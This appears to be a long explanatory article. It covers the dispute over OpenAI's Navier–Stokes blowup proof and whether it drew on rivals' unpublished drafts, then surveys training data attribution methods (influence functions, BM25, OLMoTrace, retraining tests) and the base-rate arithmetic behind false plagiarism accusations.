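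In this case the paper gave credit, but the dispute was about the announcement. OpenAI had written that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade", which the two papers contradicted, and it later changed the wording. According to eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), a collection of dated statements about both disputes, the company also said it would make updates "consistent with standard academic practice".

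### The September dispute over Navier–Stokes

Buckmaster and Alpöge's complaint was much harder to check. Both sides were trying to show that the equations of fluid motion can *blow up*, meaning the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Euler equations describe a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that smooths out motion, while the Navier–Stokes equations include viscosity. A blowup is *forced* if an outside force acts on the fluid and *unforced* if none does.

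Most of the dates in the table come from OpenAI's announcement and The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026). Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 15 | After about a year of work, Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain forced blowup for the Euler equations |
| August 22 | They verify the first AI-generated proof in Lean |
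| August 28 | OpenAI begins training a new internal model |
| September 1 | OpenAI hears that someone has solved two Millennium Prize problems and sets its agents to work on all the open ones |
| September 3 | Buckmaster, who has heard that word of his progress reached OpenAI, writes to a mathematician there |
| September 5 | The agents prove forced blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations, about 88 hours after they started |
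| September 6 | OpenAI finishes checking the proof in Lean and speaks to Buckmaster |
| September 7 | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish their results, and Buckmaster publishes his complaint |
| September 8 | OpenAI publishes its proof |

OpenAI accepts that the pair were first to prove forced blowup for the Euler equations. It is still unclear whether OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof drew on their work, either through the rumour or through the drafts they had put into Codex.

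#### What the rumour could pass on

OpenAI agrees that the rumour prompted its effort, and without the pair's work there would have been no proof on September 5. That does not make the proof derivative, because a rumour that a problem has been solved shows that the problem is worth attacking but conveys none of the solution's substance. Willison compares this to computer security, where a rumour of a flaw can now be enough for someone to set AI agents looking for it.

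It matters, then, whether the rumour included the method. The versions that circulated in public were mostly wrong. Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at the research group Epoch AI, traced them and found that none of the OpenAI employees who spread them could name a source outside the company. He was told that in the original version, Claude had proved Navier–Stokes "true", meaning that the equations never blow up. A rumour like that would have pointed OpenAI in the wrong direction. eChai Ventures' collection includes both Glazer's account and a contrary one from Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto. Bryan wrote, without saying how he knew, that OpenAI had its AI pursue a path based partly on rumours of a strategy that might work. He thought it unfair, though, to suggest that the company had trained on the pair's work.

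Other information may have passed between the two sides. In The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, says that Alpöge contacted an OpenAI employee unprompted that Wednesday, a day after the agents started. He also says his team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and could not have contributed to the mathematics. But the team didn't need that expertise to steer the agents. OpenAI says it moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them its Euler proof, and used Codex to pass useful insights between groups. If someone had heard that using a smooth outside force was the right approach, sending more agents to the forced version would have been an easy decision. The logs should show when those agents were sent.

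#### A method that both sides could have read

Buckmaster's main argument from similarity is that hardly anyone else was trying to use a smooth force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career*, he called the word "forced" a "bright red flag" when he heard how OpenAI had solved the problem. If he is right, OpenAI would have been unlikely to choose the same route in the same week by chance.

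Two facts weaken the argument. First, two of the four official versions of the prize problem ask for a blowup and allow a smooth outside force, while the other two ask for a proof that the fluid always stays smooth. Anyone looking for a blowup under those rules would naturally use the force, because it gives more freedom to build an example. Second, OpenAI says that it gave all the versions to separate groups of agents.

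The approach was also public. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had been developing forced blowups for years. Popular AI's *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (2026) notes that OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and that OpenAI's 166-page proof places its construction in a line of research that includes their work. Buckmaster credits the two mathematicians with the basic idea. *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026), which he wrote with Alpöge and a co-author, describes exactly how they used it. Claude identified the key elements of the earlier proof and reproduced its argument. Claude's first version of the new result followed the older proof closely and was too complicated, so the researchers simplified it with their own ideas.

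The short time does not prove much either, because about 10,000 agents running for 88 hours could have done as much as 880,000 hours of work, or about a century for a single agent.

Going from Euler to Navier–Stokes may also have been an obvious next step. The mathematician Terence Tao read the pair's papers before they were public and said that nothing in principle seemed to prevent the method from extending to Navier–Stokes. But OpenAI had only its own Euler proof, which was for the unforced case, and the step may have been less obvious from there than from the papers Tao read.

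The people who know the proofs disagree about how similar they are. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that Bubeck said OpenAI had solved the Euler problem by totally different means, but had used a method similar to the pair's for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's announcement says that the proofs "differ significantly", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said much the same in a post that Mills quotes. After a first look, Alpöge thought that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof resembled another Euler proof he and Buckmaster had more than it resembled the one they had published.

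These statements can all be true if the proofs share a strategy but carry it out differently. Two teams that had read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa would be expected to share a strategy. A shared detail could distinguish copying from a common source if it is missing from the earlier papers and unnecessary for the proof, such as an odd constant or an arbitrary choice of function. Because of Alpöge's remark, the unpublished proof is the natural place to look for one. The pair could release their dated drafts, and any specialist could then compare them with OpenAI's proof.

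#### What OpenAI has said about the drafts

OpenAI's statements became firmer over several days, and they cover different ways the pair's work could have reached the model. On September 6 someone at the company told Buckmaster that the model did not look up user data. Bubeck said that OpenAI did not use the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt its models. Both statements concern the agents' behaviour while they worked. Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, added that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model ran on high-security computers without live web access. None of these statements would rule out an influence through training.

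In the September 8 announcement, OpenAI admitted that it could not rule out a contribution from de-identified data used in training. Removing names from a chat protects the user's privacy but leaves the mathematics in place. Buckmaster responded that the model's training had started on August 28, after his breakthrough, and publicly asked whether it was ethical to use a customer's data to try to beat them to a result. Developers often collect data well before they use it, so the start date does not establish that the training data included anything from August, but the dates alone also cannot rule out that it included his work.

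On the evening of September 9 the company told The New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system, including through training. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reproduces the statement. The statement covers the important weeks in August, but the pair had worked for about a year. It does not cover the drafts from before July, or prompts from Alpöge's own account if he used one.

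The Pioneer reports that OpenAI based this conclusion on an investigation but has published neither the materials behind it nor the agents' full logs. Buckmaster has said he does not know whether the company used his data, and Popular AI found no proof that it did. Some coverage went further than Buckmaster, including The Week's *Proof* (2026), published in mid-October, which carried the headline claim that mathematicians say OpenAI was "just ripping off unpublished work". It also quotes the columnist Zeynep Tufekci, who asked whether the company would even be able to tell.

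The Next Web lists the facts that would help settle the matter: which products and subscriptions the two mathematicians used, whether OpenAI's rules allowed it to train on their data, and what the agents' logs contain. If both had opted out of training or used business accounts, training on their drafts would have broken OpenAI's rules, and an innocent accident would be less likely.

The pair could give an independent auditor a list of unusual phrases, constants and definitions from their drafts to search for in OpenAI's training data. De-identification would not hide these, but the search could miss a draft that OpenAI had summarised or turned into training exercises. The auditor would not need to publish either side's data.

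#### What has happened since

Buckmaster and Alpöge have since gone beyond the September result by proving blowup without any outside force in *Finite-time blow-up for the Navier-Stokes equations*. *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026) lists that paper in its references with the date November 20, 2026. According to *On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations* (2026), Claude found the proof under the pair's guidance, and they verified it in Lean.

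This shows that the pair and Claude were capable of solving a Navier–Stokes problem, but it does not settle whether OpenAI's system drew on their drafts. By then they could also read OpenAI's published proof, though anyone who suspected them of copying it could at least start by comparing the two texts.

### Public sources and private drafts

The two disputes required the same kinds of evidence, but different people held it.

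| Evidence | August: sphere packing | September: Navier–Stokes |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected source | A paper published in 2016 | Unpublished drafts in Codex |
| Proof that the source came first | The publication date | The pair's dated files, and OpenAI's records of their sessions |
| Similarity | Anyone can compare the two arguments | Anyone can compare the published proofs, but only the pair can release the other drafts |
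| Access | Likely, because the paper had been public for ten years | Only OpenAI's training and usage records can confirm or exclude it |

Howlett could report that the sphere-packing argument was ten years old without OpenAI's help, because Miller could point to a paper whose date OpenAI could not reasonably dispute. In the Navier–Stokes case, even a perfect comparison of the texts might not settle whether the model used an unpublished draft. If OpenAI's proof and the draft shared three strange constants, that would be strong evidence of a link, but the constants might have come from a public paper that nobody had thought to check. If they shared none, the model could still have learned the general approach from the draft.

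Researchers who put unpublished work into AI tools can prepare for such a dispute by keeping dated copies of every draft and recording which account and settings they used. They can also choose some constants at random where the mathematics allows it, as Carlini and colleagues did with their planted numbers. One session may leave no detectable trace in a model, but if the constants appear in someone else's proof, it will be hard to argue that they match by coincidence.

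## Testing whether the source influenced the model

Odd constants and repeated mistakes show that two texts are related. Someone with access to the model can also test whether the source affected the model's output. In training data attribution, this test is *counterfactual*. A document *influenced* an output if a model trained without that document would have been more or less likely to produce it.

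### Leaving the document out

The most direct test is to retrain the model without one document, keeping everything else the same, and compare the two models' *loss* on the disputed output. Loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a model gives a text, so it is higher when the model predicts the text badly. If removing the document lowers a sentence's probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the loss rises by ln 10, or about 2.3. This means the document had made the model more likely to produce that sentence.

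A developer would have to retrain the model without each suspected document, which is infeasible for a large model. The results also vary by chance. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* reports an experiment with 50 facts that a small model had learned. When the researchers retrained the model eight times on the same data, changing only the random seed (which sets, for example, the order of the documents), the new models knew between 80% and 92% of those facts. If a single model retrained without a document lacks an idea, that is therefore only weak evidence that the document was the source. Researchers need to compare several models trained without the document with several trained with it.

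Loss is also a poor measure for an idea, because it depends on the exact wording. A researcher can instead ask each model the same question 100 times and use a claim chart to count how many answers contain the method, however they phrase it. If 60 answers contain it before the removal and 12 do afterwards, the document influenced how often the model gives the method.

### Influence functions

*Influence functions* estimate the effect of a removal from a single trained model. Statisticians invented them, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

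influence(*z*, *q*) = ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ × *H*⁻¹ × ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *z* is a training document, *q* is the output under investigation and *L* is the loss. The *gradient* ∇*L*(*z*) lists, for each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), how fast the loss on *z* would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The *Hessian*, *H*, is a table of how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained parameters, and *H*⁻¹ is its inverse. The raised T means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

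The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. The gradient of *z* shows how the document pulls on the parameters. Multiplying it by *H*⁻¹ gives the distance the parameters would move without that pull, which is larger where the loss is nearly flat than where it is steep. The gradient of *q* converts this movement into a change in the loss on the output. Dividing by the number of training documents gives the estimated rise in that loss if the document were removed.

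A model with one parameter shows that this can work. Suppose the model fits a single number to 100 measurements, and its loss on each is half the squared distance between that number and the measurement. The best value is the average, say 4. One of the measurements is 10, and the query is 5. The gradient is 4 − 10 = −6 for the measurement and 4 − 5 = −1 for the query, and *H* is 1, so the influence is 6 and the estimated rise in loss from removing the measurement is 6/100, or 0.060. Removing it lowers the average to 3.94 and raises the loss on the query from 0.500 to 0.562, an actual rise of 0.062.

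The estimate is much less reliable for a language model. The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, but Sindlinger and colleagues note that developers rarely train neural networks that far. The usual mathematical fixes also change what the formula estimates. The Hessian of a model with 100 million parameters has 10¹⁶ entries, so nobody can compute it in full.

Researchers therefore approximate it. *Gradient similarity* leaves out the Hessian and measures how closely the two gradients point in the same direction. For a model with two parameters, the gradients (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a similarity of 1, while (1, 2) and (2, −1) have a similarity of 0. TrackStar and an older method, TRAK, compress the gradients and estimate the curvature from them. K-FAC and its refinement, EK-FAC, replace the Hessian with two much smaller tables for each layer of the network. According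 to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), several recent studies have found that influence estimates for language models can correspond only weakly to the actual effect of deleting or reweighting the examples.

### Tracing exact phrases

A much faster method searches the training data for phrases from the output. *OLMoTrace* (2025) does this for the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published their training data. For a response of around 450 tokens, it searches trillions of tokens in about 4.5 seconds.

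*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) describes a similar program. Starting from each token of the output, the program finds the longest passage that occurs word for word in the training data, then drops any passage that lies inside another. It multiplies the general frequencies of the words in each passage to pick out the rare passages, since a common phrase could come from anywhere. For each remaining passage, it retrieves up to ten documents. OLMoTrace also merges overlapping passages, which can mislead a reader. If one document contains "we measure pressure at night" and another contains "at night, when few taps are open", the merged passage may not exist in any document.

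Rewording defeats this method. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace beat a program that compares sets of small code fingerprints on seven-token snippets, but its mean reciprocal rank was 30 to 45 points lower than that program's on snippets longer than 15 tokens. Each renamed variable interrupts the match, leaving short fragments that many programs share.

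A long, rare match is good evidence that the model had access to the passage. It doesn't show influence, because the model might have produced the same words even without that document.

### An idea in 40 documents

Similarity and influence differ most when many documents contain the same idea. Suppose 40 training documents describe finding leaking pipes by measuring pressure at night, and a model trained on *k* of them proposes the method with probability *k*/(*k* + 2). Removing one of the 40 documents would lower that probability only from 95.2% to 95.1%, even though the document describes the same method. The formula is invented, but any curve that flattens as *k* grows would show the same pattern.

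| Documents removed | Documents left | Probability that the model proposes the method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 95.2% |
| 1 | 39 | 95.1% |
| 20 | 20 | 90.9% |
| 39 | 1 | 33.3% |
| All 40 | 0 | 0% |

A text search would match the output to each of the 40 documents. Yet removing any one of them lowers the probability by only about 0.1 percentage points, too little for any practical experiment to detect. Even with 10,000 answers from each model, the measured rate would typically be off by 0.2 points through chance alone. The 40 separate effects add up to less than 5 points, although removing all 40 documents together lowers the probability by 95. A leave-one-out test would therefore detect no influence from any of the documents, including the engineer's original paper.

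The investigator should remove the engineer's paper and the documents that took the method from it as a group, because without the paper those documents would also have lacked the method. Suppose that 30 of the 40 documents trace back to the paper, directly or through other works, and the other 10 describe the method independently. Removing the 30 leaves a probability of 10/12, or 83%, so the model would probably have proposed the method anyway. If all 40 trace back to the paper, the probability without them is zero. Citations and publication dates can help the investigator tell which case applies.

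### Does a text search do as well?

Influence methods take far more computing than BM25. Whether the extra cost is justified depends on which test one believes.

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue in *DATE-LM* that older tests favoured BM25 because the training examples that state a fact use nearly the same words as the question. They built a test in which shared words would help less. They chose 20 entities and, in half of the training examples about them, consistently replaced the right answer with a wrong one. For example, a cheese from Italy was described as coming from Canada. A model trained on these examples then said that Pietro Ferrero, an Italian, had died in Canada. The attribution methods had to find the training examples with the same swap. Examples that truthfully name Canada also contain the word, so a word search can't easily tell them from the altered ones.

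*Elucidating the Design Space* (October 2026) used invented facts instead, so that the test documents were the only possible source. The researchers taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model new functions, each of which always returns the same value, and rules for sorting objects into queues. They varied how many documents stated each fact, and in one version added decoys, short texts that resembled the question but concerned an irrelevant function.

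Sindlinger and colleagues (November 2026) trained small models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens, once with a certain kind of sentence and once without it. They kept only the questions that the model trained with those sentences got right and the other got wrong. Some questions were about facts and others about grammar, such as "The boy hurt himself" versus "The boy hurt herself". They then checked whether each method ranked the omitted sentences highly.

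In the table, recall for the invented functions and rules is the share of a fact's *N* documents that appear among the first *N* results. The first two rows are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Test | BM25 | Best influence method |
|---|---|---|
| Older test of facts, recall in top 50 | 87% | 26% |
| Swapped facts, recall in top 50 | 31% | 63% |
| Invented functions, recall | 100% | 76% (100% with new scoring) |
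| Invented functions with decoys, recall | 96% | 15% (100% with new scoring) |
| Invented sorting rules, recall | 100% | 19% (55% with new scoring) |
| "Himself" and "herself", precision in top 10 | 100% | 30% |

In Sindlinger and colleagues' other tests, BM25 tied with the best influence method on one type of question but did worse on the remaining two grammar patterns and on facts. The influence methods were also weak on facts, with a precision of at most 35% in the first ten results.

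The lead of influence methods in DATE-LM is also smaller than it looks. A simpler method, which compares the model's internal representations of two texts without using gradients, found 62.5% of the sources for the largest model, while gradient similarity found 62.6%. On the two smaller models, the simpler method trailed the best influence method by 12 and 3 points.

#### Why influence methods miss clear evidence

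*Elucidating the Design Space* explains part of the failure. A training document's score is usually an average over all its tokens, but only a few of them state the fact, and the rest add noise. The usual loss also gives little weight to tokens that the model already predicts well. Its gradient equals the gradient of the negative log-odds multiplied by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives the token. If the model has learned a fact so well that *p* is 0.99, this factor is 0.01, but it is 0.5 for a token with a *p* of 0.5. A token that states the fact can therefore get 50 times less weight than an irrelevant one.

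The researchers switched to the log-odds and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. With the decoys, this raised the recall of a plain comparison of gradients from 0% to 99%. Before the change, repetition had also sharply reduced the recall of some methods. TRAK's recall fell from 88% when one document stated each fact to 7% when 50 did, while BM25's recall stayed at 100%. An investigator using a standard influence method to trace a widely repeated idea could therefore miss nearly all its sources.

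### Removing the top documents and retraining

The comparisons so far count a document as a source if it states the fact. The same paper tested which documents the model needed. The researchers trained a 300-million-parameter model on 1.56 million short examples and chose 50 facts that it had learned. Labels marked 11,522 of the examples as stating one of those facts. The researchers had each method choose the same number of examples to remove, retrained the model without them, and compared its accuracy with the 86% average of models retrained on all the data.

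| Examples removed | Share of the labelled sources among them | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All the labelled sources | 100% | 9 |
| Chosen by BM25 | 76% | 15 |
| Chosen by TRAK, as published | 13% | 8 |
| Chosen by TRAK, with log-odds | 24% | 40 |
| Chosen by EK-FAC, as published | 17% | 30 |
| Chosen by EK-FAC, with both changes | 28% | 46 |

Removing every example that stated a fact barely affected whether the model could recall it. EK-FAC's selections included far fewer of these examples, but removing those selections had five times as large an effect. Influence methods are therefore better than BM25 at finding the texts the model depends on, though BM25 is better at finding texts that state the same thing as the output.

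But a model can depend on a source without having taken the idea from it. Removing the examples EK-FAC chose also lowered scores on other facts of the same kind by 14 points, while removing the labelled sources lowered them by 1 point. Some of EK-FAC's top examples apparently taught the model what an answer to that type of question looks like. An investigator who found a paper at the top of an influence ranking would still have to check that the paper contains the idea.

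Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for literary text in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. Their method, DABGO, makes one copy of the model slightly better at predicting the output and another slightly worse, then looks for the training passages whose loss differs most between the copies. They removed the top 20, 50 or 100 passages from a small collection of books and retrained the model from scratch. The loss on the output rose more than when they removed passages chosen by BM25, TrackStar or comparing embeddings. They tested only four outputs, so this is weak evidence, and it concerns style more than ideas.

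The same team ran another test that took less computation and also covered facts. They gave the model one extra training step on the chosen passages and measured how much the probability of the output changed, as a percentage of its original value. With one Wikipedia passage, BM25's choice changed the probability by 159% and DABGO's by 134%. With ten, DABGO's choices changed it by 78% and BM25's by 57%. With ten passages from the books, the changes were 355% for DABGO and 103% for BM25. The measure doesn't distinguish increases from decreases, so a passage that made the output less likely also counts as influential.

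### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict comes from the wording of the queries. BM25 did perfectly on the invented functions because each function has a unique name that appears in all its sources, and on the reflexive pronouns because the paired sentences differ by only one word, such as "himself". It did badly when the differing word also appeared in irrelevant documents. To find the sources of "Paris is in France", for example, Sindlinger and colleagues ranked documents by how much better they matched that sentence than "Paris is in Germany", so BM25 favored any sentence that mentioned France. It did considerably better when they ranked documents by the correct sentence alone.

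The studies also differ in what they count as a correct answer. BM25 has a natural advantage when the correct answer is a document that states the fact, but influence methods usually do better, even on the older data, when it is a document whose removal changes the model. Jiao and colleagues removed the ten top-ranked examples for each fact in the older test and retrained the 8-billion-parameter model. It still answered 39% of the questions correctly when BM25 had ranked the examples, but 29% when LESS, a method based on gradients, had ranked them. Yet BM25 had found 87% of the labelled sources and LESS only 4%.

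Small technical choices can reverse the ranking of methods. In DATE-LM's test with swapped facts, the 8-billion-parameter model still gave the false answer to 27% of the questions after the removal of the examples BM25 ranked highest. The figure was 1% with gradient similarity, but 33% with a version that also takes the gradients' size into account. An investigator who reports an influence score should therefore name the exact method and show how it performs on cases with known answers.

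### Do any of these tests use reworded ideas?

None of these benchmarks tests whether an influence method can trace an idea that a model has expressed in new terms. This matters because such ideas, like Gupta and Pruthi's "resonance graph", are the ones a text search is most likely to miss.

*Select or Project?* (2026) comes closest to testing whether a reworded idea can be traced to its source. It paraphrased training samples and tested whether gradients could pick out each paraphrase's original from the other samples. It treats this as a minimum requirement, since an attribution method that can't match a paraphrase with its original is unlikely to rank other influences reliably. But a paraphrase keeps all of a sample's content, while a reworded idea may keep only the method. DATE-LM swaps names but leaves the sentences unchanged. *Elucidating the Design Space* words its questions differently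 from any training document but keeps the function names.

Current methods may not do well. Sindlinger and colleagues examined the ten sentences that K-FAC ranked highest for each fact in a model trained on Wikipedia. Only 19% mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, and 66% mentioned just one. Others were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They also cite Kowal and colleagues, who found that the usual loss tends to pick out examples of general concepts in the question. A measure built around the specific trait found the relevant examples more directly. A similar measure for a reworded idea would have to respond to the method and ignore the phrasing.

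### What the older fields can contribute

Search methods from plagiarism research can narrow the candidates enough to make influence tests practical. In *Elucidating the Design Space*, EK-FAC took about 7.7 hours per 1,000 short documents on a powerful graphics processor. At that rate, after estimating the curvature, EK-FAC would take about a month to test 100,000 documents but less than an hour to test 100. BM25 finishes in seconds. The first hundred results from the best search at PAN 2026 left out few sources, but an influence test cannot recover sources that a search misses.

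Comparing feature by feature, as patent examiners do, could make the influence test more specific. Sindlinger and colleagues use the *influence contrast*, which is a document's influence on the right sentence minus its influence on a wrong one that is otherwise identical. An investigator could write a pair of sentences like this for each row of a claim chart. For the pipes, one sentence might say that the sensors take a reading every 17 minutes, and the other every 15. With the invented scores in this example, the contrast reverses the ranking.

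| Document | Influence on "17 minutes" | Influence on "15 minutes" | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| General textbook on water networks | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Engineer's paper | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The textbook has more influence on the output as a whole, but the engineer's paper has more influence on the detail that distinguishes it from other work. Contrasts do not always help. In the grammar tests, they were essential for two of the four patterns but made little difference for the other two.

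The third contribution is a set of test pairs whose sources are known, which would provide the missing benchmark for reworded ideas. Researchers could train a model on a random half of a set of papers, then ask it to solve the problem that each paper in the full set addresses. If the model uses a paper's method much more often when the paper was in its training data, some of those answers must derive from the papers, and an influence method should rank the right paper highly for them. Experts could confirm that the answers reuse the method without copying the paper's wording.

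#### A test of known documents

Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, show how to test whether suspected documents influenced a model. Volunteers had made 125 edits to Wikipedia about animal welfare, and the researchers tested whether such edits influence language models. They paired 36 of the edited sections with other sections of the same articles, then asked 80 questions about animal welfare and 90 control questions about the same companies and people.

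With TrackStar, edited sections made up 68% of the five top-ranked documents for the animal welfare questions and 52% for the control questions, where chance would give 50%. The researchers then trained a smaller model further on 118 edited sections and 118 unrelated Wikipedia passages, with one run for each of five random orders. They ranked these documents with MAGIC, a method that traces influence backwards through the training steps. For the animal welfare questions, all of the top ten were edited sections in every run. For the control questions, between four and six were.

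The control questions are a good precaution because they rule out the possibility that the edited sections are simply longer or better written. But the comparison passages in the second test were not about animal welfare, and the researchers acknowledge that the influence could come from any text on the subject rather than these edits specifically. Someone investigating an AI output needs stricter controls, namely other papers on the same problem that the accuser did not write. The individual rankings were also less stable than the totals, since even the most consistent section reached the top ten in only four of the five runs.

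The experiments show that these edits can influence a model trained on them, but not what the edits did to any commercial model, because the researchers supplied the training documents themselves.

### What each level of access allows

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) sorts attribution methods by the information they use: gradients, the model's internal representations, separate embeddings, or shared words. Someone who sees only the output can use just the last two.

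| The investigator has | Possible tests | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Only the outputs | Search for sources, compare features, ask the same question many times | Whether the model saw the source, unless it reproduces rare details |
| The model's weights (its trained parameters) | Compare the gradients of the output and of suspected papers; check whether the model finds a planted number unusually probable | Whether the source was in the training data |
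| The weights and the training data | Search the data for the source and its repetitions, trace exact phrases, rank documents by influence | The true effect of removing the source |
| The means to retrain | Remove the source with everything that took the idea from it, and retrain several times | Little, if the documents to remove are all known |

An investigator needs only the model's weights to compute an influence score for any paper, whether or not the developer trained on it. A high score means that training on the paper would push the model towards the output, but it is not evidence of access to the paper.

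A model could not have taken an idea from a source if neither the source nor anything derived from it was in the training data, the prompt or the documents fetched during the task. Checking this requires searching for translations and reworded summaries as well as the source itself.

If the suspected source is recent user data, as in the Navier–Stokes dispute, the developer could avoid retraining from scratch by returning to a version of the model saved before that data was added and repeating only the later stages without it. Testing the influence of a paper that was in the prompt or fetched during the task requires no retraining. Running the model again without that paper, as Wang and colleagues did, tests the same counterfactual with a tiny fraction of the computation.

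### Models that record where their behaviour came from

Developers could also build tracing into a model from the start. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DebugLM*, trained models to name the dataset behind an answer. Each training example appears twice, once as usual and once with a special marker before the question and a dataset label after the answer. Users normally see an ordinary answer, but a developer who adds the marker to a question also gets the label.

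With five datasets, the two tested models named the right one about 96% of the time. A separate small classifier reading the answers did slightly better, at 98% to 99%, and BM25 got 57% to 58%. The models' labels seem to depend on more than style, because when answers were limited to a single letter, the models still named the right dataset in most cases, while the classifier and BM25 failed.

A dataset label would rarely help someone trace an idea. The five datasets cover very different subjects, such as medical conversations and questions about fictional authors. A label for "scientific papers" would cover millions of documents. Mo and colleagues decided against labelling each document because it would take too much computing and because models often learn a behaviour from many examples together. A label is also the model's prediction of where an answer comes from, and nobody has checked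 it by removing the dataset and retraining.

Steerling-8B, described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), is another model designed for tracing. It was trained to pass its predictions through a layer of concepts that people can name, drawn from a library of more than 33,000. For any part of an answer, it can show the concepts involved and retrieve training passages that the model represents similarly. The paper describes these passages as similar and does not claim that they caused the answer. They could still help an investigator find the source of a reworded idea, if the model represents both versions by the same concepts, but the investigator would have to test the influence separately.

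### Models trained only on text before a certain date

An outsider who wants to check whether a model needed a source usually can't run the developer's older versions, but can use models that researchers have trained only on text from before a chosen date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several, including ChronoGPT, which has a separate version for each year from 1999 to 2024, and TiMaGPT, which has twelve versions with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022. Others have much earlier cutoffs. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens of text from before 1913.

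If such a model fails to find the method, that proves even less than a failure by the developer's older version, because these models are much weaker. TiMaGPT is the size of the smallest GPT-2, from 2019, and could not attempt the sphere-packing proof even if its training data ended just before the 2016 paper. This test works better for simple ideas, such as measuring pressure at night, than for research mathematics.

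*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a current model to pretend the year is 2015 doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially if the question is only indirectly connected with that knowledge. Such a prompt is therefore no substitute for a model with a real cutoff. Later knowledge can also leak into a model with a real cutoff, for instance through a modern introduction to an old book. The developers of Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1930, avoided the newest AI tools for converting scanned pages into text because these can insert modern facts.

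The cutoff therefore needs testing. Researchers measure the model's loss, or how poorly it predicts the text, on accounts of events from different years. The loss should rise for events after the cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese, compares the result with a control model, since later events may be harder for any model to predict. Luo and colleagues built a test of 2,344 events for the same purpose. An investigator who wants to use such a model should also search its training data for the source and for anything that repeats the idea.

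## How often an accusation would be wrong

Few investigators can retrain a model or search its training data, so most accusations rest on a resemblance that a program or a reader has noticed. Even a good detector sometimes flags an output that was not derived from the suspected source. How often an accusation is wrong depends heavily on how common derivation is among the documents checked and how many comparisons were made, and accusers rarely give either number.

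### The base rate

Suppose a conference runs a detector with 51.3% recall on 1,000 AI-written proposals. That recall is the lower of the two figures Gupta and Pruthi measured when models had to find the copied paper themselves. Their test contained only copies, so the false-positive rate is unknown, and this example assumes 5%.

The *base rate* is the share of the proposals that derive from an earlier work, whether or not the detector flags them. In Gupta and Pruthi's study, source authors confirmed a share of 24%. At that base rate, 240 of 1,000 proposals are derivative. The detector flags 123 of them and 38 of the other 760, so 76% of its flags are right. At a base rate of 2%, the same detector flags 10 of the 20 derivative proposals and 49 of the other 980, so only 17% of its flags are right.

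| Base rate | Derivative proposals flagged | Other proposals flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 49 | 17% |
| 10% | 51 | 45 | 53% |
| 24% | 123 | 38 | 76% |
| 36% | 185 | 32 | 85% |

Below a base rate of about 9%, most of the accusations would be false. Lowering the false-positive rate helps more than raising recall. For nine in ten flags to be correct at a base rate of 2%, the conference would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. Confirming a rate that low requires testing the detector on thousands of innocent documents. Even if it flagged none of 3,000, the investigator could only be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.1%.

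The base rate is hard to know in advance. The 24% comes from systems built in 2024 and mostly from one field. The base rate also depends on which documents the investigator checks, because proposals that a specialist has already complained about probably include a higher share of derivative ones than a random sample. An investigator who doesn't know the base rate can calculate the result for several plausible values, as in the table, and report all the results.

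### Searching a large collection

The 5% above is the chance that the detector flags an innocent proposal at all. A search through a collection compares the proposal with every paper in it, and each comparison can produce a false match. With 100,000 papers and a false-positive rate of 0.1% per comparison, a search returns about 100 false matches. If the true source is also in the collection and the program finds it, about 1 match in 101 is correct.

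At a rate of 1 in 100,000, each search would still return one chance match on average, and about 63% of innocent outputs would match something. Reducing that share to 1% would require a rate of 1 in 10 million.

In practice, some comparisons are more likely than others to produce a chance match. A paper on whale song will never match a proposal about leaking pipes, so the chance matches will mostly be papers about pipes. The shared topic will make them look more convincing, like the news reports of the same event that BM25 flagged in Guo and colleagues' test.

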